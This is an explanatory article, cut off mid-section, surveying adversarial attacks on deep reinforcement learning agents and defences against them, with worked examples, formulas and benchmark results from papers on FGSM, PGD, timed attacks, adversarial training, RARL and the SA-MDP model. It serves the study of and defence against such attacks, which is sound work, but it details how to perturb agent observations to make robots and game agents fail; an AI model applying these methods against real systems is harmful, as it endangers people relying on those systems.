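# Defending reinforcement learning agents against adversarial perturbations, and the evaluation settings the field shares

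## What is attacked, and how robustness is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and researchers have used it to train agents that play video games, control robots and drive cars. A carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can overturn its output, even when the change is too small for a person to notice. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that game-playing agents have it too. An agent trained to play Pong missed the ball after a change so small that it disappears when the frame is converted back to ordinary 8-bit form.

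Many papers propose ways to train agents that withstand adversarial perturbations. Each paper must choose an attacker, a limit on what the attacker can do, and a way to measure the damage. These choices matter about as much as the training method, because an agent that looks robust under one set of choices can fail badly under another.

### States, observations and returns

At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent receives an observation, picks an action a, and collects a reward while the environment moves to its next state. The policy, π, maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with each reward discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes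 action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

For example, a robot might move along a walkway of five squares, with a charging dock on square 3 and a drop beyond each end. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 10, going over the edge gives −10, and either event ends the episode. Every other step gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the policy is to step towards the dock. Square 4 is one step from the dock, so V(4) = 10. Square 5 is two steps away, so V(5) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stepping the wrong way from square 4 leads to square 5, so Q(4, right) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

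Now suppose someone tampers with the position sensor so that it reads 2 on square 4. This is an observation perturbation, which changes what the agent sees but not the true state. The policy chooses the right action for square 2, so the robot steps right, onto square 5. If the tampering stops there, the robot turns round and its return is 8.1, which is 1.9 lower than the original 10. If the sensor reads 2 once more, the robot walks over the edge and its return is 0.9 × (−10) = −9, which is 19 lower. The harm depends on where the whole sequence of errors leads, whereas an attack on an image classifier succeeds once the label changes.

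Most of the defended agents learn by one of three algorithms.

- **DQN** (deep Q-network) learns the Q-function: the network takes in an observation and outputs one number per available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. Training pulls each number towards the reward that followed plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.
- **DDPG** (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns an actor, which maps the observation to one exact action such as a set of motor torques, and a critic, which estimates that action's Q-value. Training shifts the actor's output in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises.
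- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) learns a policy that outputs probabilities, in robot control usually a bell curve around a mean action, together with an estimate of V. Each update makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and clips the change so that the new policy stays close to the old one.

These differences affect how an agent can be attacked. A DQN's outputs show which actions are bad. PPO has no Q-function, and its value function V is a poor substitute because it rates the false state, while the harm comes from the action taken in the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore fits a separate Q-function to each trained agent in order to attack it. Agents may also choose actions differently in testing than in training. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement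 Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), PPO agents sample actions from their policy during training but take the most probable action in the main tests.

The same nine tasks recur across papers. Five are robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, which earn reward mainly for moving forward: Hopper (one leg, 11 sensor readings), Walker2d (two legs, 17 readings), HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner, 17), Ant (four legs, 111) and Humanoid (376). Four are Atari games that the agent plays from the screen: Pong, with scores from −21 to 21; Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road and good agents score about 34; BankHeist, a maze chase with scores around 1,300; and RoadRunner, where the agent flees a coyote, with scores above 40,000.

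### What an attacker may alter, and what it may know

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by the part of the decision loop that the attacker alters. To alter observations, an attacker might plant malicious software in the program that processes camera images, or interfere with a wireless link. To alter actions, an attacker corrupts the signal between the controller and the motor. The attacker can also change the environment's dynamics, for instance by altering a road's surface or the distribution of a robot's mass. In games with several players, an attacker can be one of the players and choose moves that lead to situations the agent handles badly, even though the agent's observations are accurate.

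The boundaries between these are partly a matter of convention. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) classifies action attacks under altered dynamics. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, point out that showing the agent s̃ in place of s has the same effect as replacing its policy in s with its policy in s̃. In practice, though, an attacker who directly controls the actions can force any of them, while one who controls the observations can only obtain actions that the policy would choose for some observation the attacker can show it. Much of the work on defences consists of shrinking that set of actions.

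Observation perturbations are among the most studied attacks, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and they are the main subject here. Zhang and colleagues model them with the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which the adversary may replace the agent's observation of state s only with a member of a permitted set B(s). The attacks happen at test time, when the network's weights no longer change. In poisoning, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the data or rewards from which the agent learns.

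Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may be able to query the network. Black-box attackers can train a substitute agent and craft perturbations for it in the hope that they also work on the target. Huang and colleagues found that they often do, though they are less effective the less the attacker knows. An attacker who can query the network can also estimate gradients by nudging each input up and down, which takes two queries per input. Huang and colleagues' Atari agents received the last four frames at 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so a single gradient would take 56,448 queries at every step of the game. Defence papers mostly assume a white-box attacker, which is the cautious choice.

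### The budget

Without a limit on the perturbation the problem is trivial, since the attacker could show the agent anything. The usual limit is the l-infinity ball of radius ε around the true observation:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every component i }

The ball is box-shaped, so at each step the attacker may change every component at once, each by up to ε, regardless of the changes made at earlier steps.

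Atari pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the agent receives it scaled to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 1/255 therefore permits a change of one grey level per pixel, the smallest difference an 8-bit image can hold, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Some attack papers use smaller budgets. Sun and colleagues attack Pong at 0.0002, about a twentieth of a grey level, so the attacker must change the numbers after the software has converted them from the stored image. Results at that scale are evidence about the network more than about attacks through a camera.

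MuJoCo readings include both angles and speeds, so a single ε in raw units would make little sense, and the budget applies to normalised readings. For their DDPG agents, Zhang and colleagues divided each reading by its standard deviation, measured on data from a vanilla agent, which is trained by the standard algorithm with no defence. At ε = 0.05, the attacker may shift each reading by up to 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.02 radians for a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.4 radians. Two groups who normalise with data from different agents can therefore report the same ε but allow different physical disturbances.

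Small budgets do damage because there are many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a single linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by the budget ε in the harmful direction changes the output by εmn. With 28,224 pixels, a budget of 1/255 and weights averaging 0.01, the output changes by about 1.1, though nobody would see the changes to the pixels. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so it is a weak test.

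### Finding a harmful perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. Let J be a loss that grows as the network moves away from the answer the attacker wants to spoil. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every component by the full budget:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Reinforcement learning has no correct labels for an attack to target, so Huang and colleagues treated the policy's preferred action as the correct label. For DQN, they first converted the Q-values into probabilities, because choosing the highest value has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

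A toy Q-network with two readings and two actions, A and B, shows the method at work:

Q(A) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)  Q(B) = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

At the observation (0.5, 0.4), Q(A) is 0.4 and Q(B) is 0.1, so the agent picks A with a lead of 0.3. Near this point the lead equals 2x₂ − 0.5, so it depends only on the second reading, x₂. With ε = 0.2, FGSM lowers x₂ from 0.4 to 0.2. Q(A) is then 0.2 and Q(B) is 0.3, so the agent picks B.

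The gradient describes the network only close to the point where the attacker computes it, and FGSM was made to be fast, not optimal, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves any component that has left the box back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

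xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵗ)) )

where Π is the projection back into the box. They also restart the search from random points inside it, and the toy network shows why. At the observation (0.3, 0.4) the agent again prefers A, by 0.2 to 0. Following the gradient lowers both readings together until both Q-values are zero. There the gradient is zero as well, and the attack stalls at a tie. Yet the point (0.5, 0.2) lies within the same budget of 0.2 and makes B the winner by 0.3 to 0.2. A search that starts from (0.5, 0.3) reaches it easily.

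Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They granted that isolated worse points might exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show such a point in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts, but exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two. Attacks on agents are often much less thorough. The standard test that Zhang and colleagues used on DQN takes ten steps from the true observation, with a typical step size of ε/10, so a component reaches the edge of the box only if all ten steps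 move it in the same direction.

### Bounds that no attack can cross

A failed attack leaves open whether a better one exists. Output bounds approach the question from the other side: they are limits that the network's outputs cannot cross for any input in the box. Interval bound propagation is the cheapest way to get them, at a cost of about two ordinary passes through the network. It describes the possible inputs to a layer by a centre μ and a radius r. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b,

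new centre = Wμ + b  new radius = |W| r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The radii add up and never cancel, because each input may move in whichever direction does more harm. A ReLU, the operation max(0, z), never falls as z grows, so one simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

In the toy network at (0.5, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, the centres before the ReLU are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, and both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The ranges are therefore 0.2 to 0.6 for A and −0.1 to 0.3 for B, and the ReLU raises B's lower bound to 0. A's lowest value (0.2) is below B's highest (0.3), so the bounds can't show whether a perturbation within ε could change the chosen action.

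| Budget ε | Bounds on Q(A) | Bounds on Q(B) | Do the bounds prove that A stays on top? | Smallest lead of A that is really possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.3 | No | 0.1 |
| 0.20 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.5 | No | −0.1 |

The first row certifies that no attack within that budget, known or unknown, changes the action. In the middle row the action is also safe, but the bounds are too loose to show it. Q(A) falls to 0.2 only when the first reading is 0.4, and Q(B) rises to 0.3 only when the same reading is 0.6. Interval arithmetic does not account for this shared input, so here it certifies only budgets below 0.075, half of the true limit of 0.15. In deep networks the looseness builds up from layer to layer, though Gowal and colleagues found that when a network is trained on its own bounds, it adapts and they become fairly tight.

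### Natural, attack and worst-attack reward

For whole episodes, papers report total reward, usually averaged over some tens of episodes. Natural reward is the total without an attack. Attack reward is the total under one named attack, and worst-attack reward is the lowest total among all the attacks a paper tried. The ideal measure would be the lowest expected total over every permitted sequence of perturbations. Nobody computes this in practice because, as Oikarinen and colleagues explain, finding the worst perturbations is NP-hard (no efficient method is known), and the number of trajectories to check grows exponentially with episode length. Apart from sampling noise, worst-attack reward may therefore overestimate the true worst case but cannot underestimate it.

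Testing an agent only against weak perturbations can greatly overestimate its robustness. Zhang and colleagues' vanilla PPO agent for Walker2d had a natural reward of about 4,620. It earned 4,480 under random noise and 4,469 under an attack that pushes the action as far as possible from the original, but only 914 under the attack with the separately fitted Q-function. The same can happen with defended agents. Sun and colleagues tested an Ant agent that used Zhang and colleagues' defence. It earned 4,986 under random noise, more than its natural reward of 4,292, but −1,296 under an attack trained by reinforcement learning.

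Rewards that rise under attack are a warning sign about the attack. Oikarinen and colleagues found that one of their own agents' scores on Freeway rose from 33.2 to 33.4 as the PGD budget grew. They attribute this to the attack, which is designed only to change the agent's action and may well lead it to choose a better one.

Summary figures also need care. Sun and colleagues report an average reward over five attacks, which is 2,855 for the Ant agent, and adding another weak attack would raise it. A small gap between natural reward and reward under attack is also weak evidence of robustness by itself. One Walker2d agent in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had never learned to walk, so its reward fell only from −11 to −11.55 under the strongest attack they tried.

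## First attacks and first defences, 2017 to 2019

In the first half of 2017, three groups published attacks on agents that play Atari games. By the end of the year, several researchers had tried to defend agents by training them under attack, as others already did with image classifiers. This worked much less well for agents than it had for classifiers.

### Attacking every frame

Huang and colleagues tested whether the weakness depended on how an agent had learned. They used DQN, TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) to train agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Unlike DQN, TRPO and A3C learn action probabilities directly. TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, limits how far each update may move the policy, and A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different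 random starting weights, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged the scores over ten episodes.

None of the algorithms protected agents against the attacks, and DQN agents were the most vulnerable. In many cases, an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, cut the score by half or more.

The group also tried a budget that limits the total change over the whole input but not the change to any one pixel. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. For the same ε, this attack did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the best use of the budget was to draw a fake ball below the real one. In most games, these perturbations also transferred well, doing nearly as much harm when the attacker computed them on an agent trained by another algorithm. However, they are visible, and a defence designed for small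 changes to every pixel does not cover them.

### Choosing the moment

An attacker who alters every frame is easier to detect, and most of the effort goes to waste, because in Pong it hardly matters what the agent does while the ball is far away. In an episode of L steps there are 2ᴸ ways to choose which steps to attack, too many to search. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a shortcut. They measured how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite,

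c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

and attacked only when c(s) reached a threshold. (For DQN they turned the Q-values into probabilities, as Huang's group had.) At those steps they used an iterative attack from image classification to make the least-preferred action come out on top, with a budget of 0.007, a little under two grey levels. Across five games, attacking about a quarter of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them.

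DQN agents were again more vulnerable than A3C agents in most games. The exception was Pong, one of the games where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially weak. The two groups used different attacks, so the ranking of algorithms probably depends partly on the attack.

Lin and colleagues also showed that an attacker can steer an agent to a chosen situation. They trained a network to predict future video frames, sampled 2,000 sequences of actions, and refined the ones predicted to end closest to the target. They then perturbed the observation so that the agent would take the first action of the best sequence, and planned again from the resulting situation. For targets less than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the frames are harder to predict.

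Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the value function, which estimates how much reward the agent is about to collect, to decide when to attack. With an A3C agent playing Pong, they injected FGSM perturbations only when the estimate was above 1.4. This was very effective with about 120 perturbations per episode, while perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 and did little. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing one for every frame, which helps an attacker with limited computing time.

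Timing matters for defences too, because an agent that keeps its action on nine frames out of ten can still lose every point if the attack changes its action on the tenth, when the ball arrives.

### Adversarial training, from images to agents

For image classifiers, adversarial training means minimising the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

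where θ stands for the network's weights and y is the correct label. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so y stays valid however the attacker changes x. An agent has no such label. The early papers therefore let the agent play under attack and left the standard algorithm to learn from whatever happened next. With DQN, the altered observations enter the replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the algorithm draws random batches. With TRPO they enter the rollouts, the fresh episodes that supply each update.

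Training an agent under attack makes learning harder in ways that don't arise in image classification. The agent must discover by trial and error which action leads to reward when its observation is misleading. The attacker also recomputes the perturbations as the network changes, and a strong attack may leave too little reward to learn from.

Kos and Song published the earliest of these attempts. They trained a Pong agent normally until it played optimally, then trained it further with either random noise or FGSM perturbations on every frame. Both kinds of retraining made it more resistant to FGSM, even at larger perturbation budgets than those used in training. However, a map of the actions the network chose at points around a single frame looked more fragmented after retraining. They warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed, but did not test any.

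Behzadan and Munir had already shown that altered observations can stop an agent from learning. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), they asked whether an agent could recover. They took DQN agents that had nearly finished learning Pong or Breakout and attacked each further training observation with probability p, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004 (about one grey level). At p = 0.2 and 0.4, the scores fell and then recovered. At 0.8 and 1.0, they did not recover during the experiment. Behzadan and Munir suggest that before an agent can recover, the replay buffer must collect enough attacked frames for the random batches to represent them.

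The recovered agents played almost as well as the originals without an attack, and better when FGSM altered every frame. But the gain under attack was small in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues reported that the score on Pong rose from −21 to −5, so the agent went from losing every point to losing by about 21 to 16 on average.

Two other groups worked on robot control. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues used the perturbation

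δ = ε ∇ₛ ‖μ(s)‖²

where μ(s) is the policy's mean action. It pushes the agent towards larger motor commands, which can make a robot unstable. They kept the full gradient instead of only its signs because the readings are in different physical units. As a result ε sets a strength and not a limit, and nobody can compare it directly with the budgets in other papers. They trained with TRPO and raised the frequency of the perturbations gradually, since otherwise the agents failed to converge.

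On the inverted pendulum, a pole that the agent must keep upright, this training made agents much more robust to disturbances of the true state. When Mandlekar and colleagues varied physical properties such as mass and friction, random perturbations in training helped nearly as much as adversarial ones. These results are also weaker evidence because they trained 15 agents of each type and reported the one with the best learning curve, since the others varied so much. The method also covers perturbed observations, but they left those results out for lack of space.

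Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, improved the attacker's objective. Huang and colleagues had lowered the probability of the best action. Pattanaik and colleagues instead raised the probability of the worst action a_w, the one with the lowest Q-value, by minimising

J(s) = −log π(a_w|s)

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to its best action, 0.3 to one that is almost as good, and 0.1 to one that loses the ball. One perturbation changes these to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, and another to 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The first scores higher on Huang's loss because it makes the best action less likely, but the agent then picks the second-best action and loses almost nothing. The second scores higher on Pattanaik's loss because it makes the worst action more likely, and the agent loses the ball. Lin's group had already targeted the least-preferred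 action. Pattanaik's group also sampled several step sizes along the gradient and kept the one whose resulting action had the lowest Q-value in the true state.

For DDPG they followed the gradient of the critic's estimate Q(s, U(s)), where U is the actor:

∇ₛQ = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂U)(∂U/∂s)

The term ∂Q/∂s measures how the estimate would change if the robot were actually in another state, but an observation attack changes only what the robot observes. Only the other term, which measures the effect of the changed action, describes harm the attacker can do. The check in the true state partly compensates for this error.

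The new attack did more damage than Huang's on two small control tasks. The group then trained already trained agents further under the attack and compared them with vanilla agents that had the same number of training steps. The retrained agents scored better over a wide range of pole lengths, masses and other physical parameters. But the group did not test them on attacked observations, even though it had trained them against that threat.

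By the end of 2017, the evidence that adversarial training protects agents against perturbed observations came from tests on Pong and Breakout that used the same one-step attack the agents had trained on. When Zhang and colleagues retested the approach in 2020 with stronger attacks, it did not reliably help.

### Training against an opponent who pushes

Another line of work treats robustness as a game between the agent and an opponent who interferes with the world. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents trained in simulation to cope with real robots, whose mass and friction never quite match the simulator. They borrowed an idea from control theory, that one can treat such errors as extra forces. A floor with more friction than expected, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. The agent's policy μ and the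 opponent's policy ν play for

max over μ, min over ν of E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ) ]  with aₜ ~ μ(sₜ), oₜ ~ ν(sₜ)

where oₜ is a set of forces on the robot's body, such as a push on Hopper's foot, and the next state depends on both aₜ and oₜ. Finding the exact equilibrium is intractable, so the method (RARL) alternates: it trains the agent for a while with the opponent fixed, then the opponent with the agent fixed, and so on. The maximum force has to be chosen with care, since an opponent who is too strong can prevent the agent from ever doing the task.

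The group trained 50 agents per task. RARL agents did better than TRPO agents when mass or friction changed, and when a newly trained opponent pushed them. Without disturbances, the best RARL agent scored 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,418 for the best TRPO agent. On Hopper, the two were about equal (3,590 and 3,614).

Later users of RARL had mixed success. In a driving simulation, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that RARL policies earned about as much reward as the undefended baseline when a trained opponent disturbed the steering and acceleration. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) suggests that training can become unstable when the opponent learns faster than the agent and then disturbs it too strongly.

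*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) gives the opponent a share in the agent's own action. In its "noisy" version the agent proposes a, the opponent proposes b, and the environment receives a mixture of the two:

max over π, min over π̄ of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, (1 − α)aₜ + αbₜ) ]  with aₜ ~ π(sₜ), bₜ ~ π̄(sₜ)

In the noisy game, the opponent supplies a tenth of each motor command when α = 0.1, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning when α = 0. In the probabilistic game, the opponent's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. The probabilistic game always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the agent may need to randomise in the noisy game.

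In both objectives the agent's policy receives the true state sₜ. An attacker on observations plays a different game:

max over π, min over ν of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  with aₜ ~ π(ν(sₜ)), ν(sₜ) in B(sₜ)

where ν(sₜ) is the observation that the attacker shows the agent. Take the robot on the walkway, with its dock on square 3. If someone shoves it from square 4 to square 5, the sensor reads 5 and the robot turns back. Training against shoves rewards a robot for responding quickly and fully to each new reading. If the sensor reads 2 while the robot stands on square 4, that same quick response sends it towards the edge.

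An opponent that controls a tenth of the motor command also keeps that control whatever policy the agent learns. But the harm from a false observation depends on the policy network as well as the environment, as Sun and colleagues note. RARL does not train the agent to change how its network responds to false readings.

The opponent can also be another player. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. The opponents won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated, because observing them disrupted the victim's network. Retraining a victim protected it against that opponent, but the same method could then be used to train a new opponent that beat it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) later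 applied RARL's use of a learning opponent to observation attacks.

### A student network that learns from labels

Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to give the agent labels after all. Their method, Robust Student-DQN, splits the agent in two. A Q-network learns in the ordinary way, from unperturbed observations. A student network S learns to imitate its choices and plays the game, both in training and afterwards. Only the student trains on attacked observations:

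L = −log σ(S(s̃))ₐ*  with a* = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

Here s̃ is the observation after a PGD attack on the student, and σ turns the student's outputs into probabilities. The Q-network selects the target action a* from the true observation, and the student is trained to select the same action from the perturbed one. This is the same problem as adversarially training an image classifier, with a* in place of the label, and perturbations no longer disturb the learning of Q-values.

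Because the student is in effect a classifier, Fischer and colleagues could also train it on interval bounds, so that the right action scores highest for every input within the bounds. They gradually raised the perturbation budget from 0 to 1/255 over most of the training. The table gives average scores over 15 games. The attack is a four-step PGD with a budget of 0.004.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | PGD-trained student, no attack | PGD-trained student, attacked | Bound-trained student, no attack | Bound-trained student, average certified budget in grey levels |
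|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 27.9 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 3 | 113 | 121 | 154 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 | 90.5 | 1.38 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 | 5,167 | 1.23 |

On Pong, the PGD-trained student kept nearly all of its score under an attack about as large as the one that had left Behzadan and Munir's agent at −5. Training for certificates lowered scores more. The bound-trained student scored only 5.1 on Pong and lost almost half the DQN's score on RoadRunner. The last column averages over the states the agent visited, so a value above 1 does not mean that every frame was safe against a change of one grey level. A certified action may also be a bad one, because the certificate only guarantees that the action stays the same.

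The agents were weak by later standards. Each trained for only 4 million frames, and on BankHeist they usually learned to clear just the first level, so the undefended DQN scored 222, while later agents score around 1,300.

The method also needs a short list of actions to use as labels. Atari games have such a list, but a robot's motor commands vary continuously, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear way to extend the method to continuous actions.

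## The state-adversarial model and smoothness training, 2020

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proposed a training penalty that works for robots as well as games. It is based on a formal model of the attack, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), and on a theorem that bounds how much reward an agent can lose to an attacker if its choice of action changes little when its observation changes.

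### The attacker as part of the model

An ordinary Markov decision process is a tuple (S, A, R, p, γ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R(s, a, s′) the reward, p(s′|s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and γ the discount factor. The SA-MDP adds one element:

(S, A, B, R, p, γ)

B maps each state s to the set B(s) of observations the attacker may show the agent in that state. The attacker is a function ν that maps s to an observation ν(s) in B(s). At each step the agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), while the reward and the next state depend on the true state s.

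Suppose the policy π is fixed and the attacker plays as well as possible. The value that remains, Ṽ(s), satisfies the Bellman equation

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

The false observation ŝ appears only inside the policy. If the number of states is small, one can solve the equation by starting from any guess for Ṽ and repeatedly applying its right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 460 passes are enough to reduce it to a hundredth of its original size.

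When the agent's policy is fixed, it is part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so an optimal deterministic adversary exists. Reinforcement learning can also be used to train an attacker, as the same group did a year later.

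### Three states in which the best policy earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with an environment of three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of S1 and 1 for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show any of the three states at any time. (The paper's list of transitions disagrees with its rewards in places, but its computed values fit this version.)

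Without an attacker, the best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from every state. An attacker can reduce this value to zero. When the agent is in S1, the attacker shows it S2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the attacker shows it S1, so the agent moves and earns nothing.

An agent that tosses a coin at every step ignores its observations, so the attacker cannot influence it. It earns 0.5 per step on average, for a value of 50.

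| Policy | Value from S1 under attack | Value from S2 under attack | Value from S3 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

There are eight deterministic policies. Six of them stay in some states and move in others, and the attacker can hold all six to zero by showing whichever state triggers the wrong action. The other two are "always stay" and "always move". Neither is at least as good as the coin toss from every state, which proves the first of two negative results: in an SA-MDP, a random policy can be better than any deterministic one. A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper found this unsurprising, because the agent and the attacker are playing a zero-sum game, and randomising often helps in such games. (Anyone who always plays rock loses to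 an opponent who knows it.)

The second result is that an optimal policy, meaning one at least as good as every other policy from every state, does not always exist. In the example, such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as "always stay" does, so the agent must always stay when it sees S2 or S3. To earn anything from S1, the agent must sometimes move when it sees S1. But then the attacker can show S1 while the agent is in S2, which lowers the value of S2 below 100.

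So a designer has to decide which states matter more. If every episode starts in S1, the coin toss scores 50 and always staying scores 0. If episodes start equally often in each state, always staying is better, with an average of 66.7 against 50 for the coin toss. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that the same difficulty arises when several agents act together. A 2024 revision of the model restores an optimal policy by adding assumptions about what the attacker may show.

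Both results concern policies that depend only on the current observation. An agent with memory can do better. In the three-state example, an agent that stores its starting state and its past actions can always determine its current state, whatever the attacker shows it, and can earn the full 100.

### How much reward an attacker can take

Zhang and colleagues then prove a more useful result, which uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If an agent gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for one observation, and 0.5 each for another, the distance is 0.2. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no action has positive probability under both.

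Let V be the value of a policy without an attack and Ṽ its value under the optimal adversary. Then

maxₛ [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · maxₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

with α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] R_max

where R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step. The constant α depends on the environment and the discount factor but not on the policy, so the only part that training can reduce is the distance. That is the case for adding a penalty on it. The penalty can't replace the ordinary objective, though. The coin toss has a distance of zero and loses nothing under attack, but in most environments it earns very little to begin with.

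The constant is 19,802 at γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the value by more than 200, and the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. For an agent in the three-state environment that picks the rewarding action with probability 0.55 in every state, the distance is 0.1. The attack lowers its value from 55 to 45, a loss of 10, whereas the bound allows a loss of 1,980.

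A reviewer asked whether the factor 1/(1 − γ)² could be replaced by 1/(1 − γ), which would make the bound about a hundred times smaller. Zhang and colleagues replied that they saw no obvious way to do it. The larger factor is needed when a single mistake has lasting consequences. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step on its feet and −1 for every step after a fall, and can't get up again. It never falls when it observes its true state, but falls with probability 0.001 each time it sees a certain false observation. An attacker who keeps showing it that observation lowers the robot's value from 100 to about 82, a loss of 18.2, which is close to the bound of 19.8.

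(For slip probabilities below about 0.0001, the loss even exceeds the published bound, by up to 1%. The derivation leaves a factor of 1/(1 − γ) out of one term. With the factor restored, α becomes 2R_max/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 here.)

The bound is therefore loose where the effects of errors fade quickly and nearly exact where errors are irreversible. Researchers have kept using its components. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), for example, bases its analysis on the same tuple, the same kind of permitted set and the same largest total variation distance.

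### Penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN

The penalty has the same general form for every algorithm:

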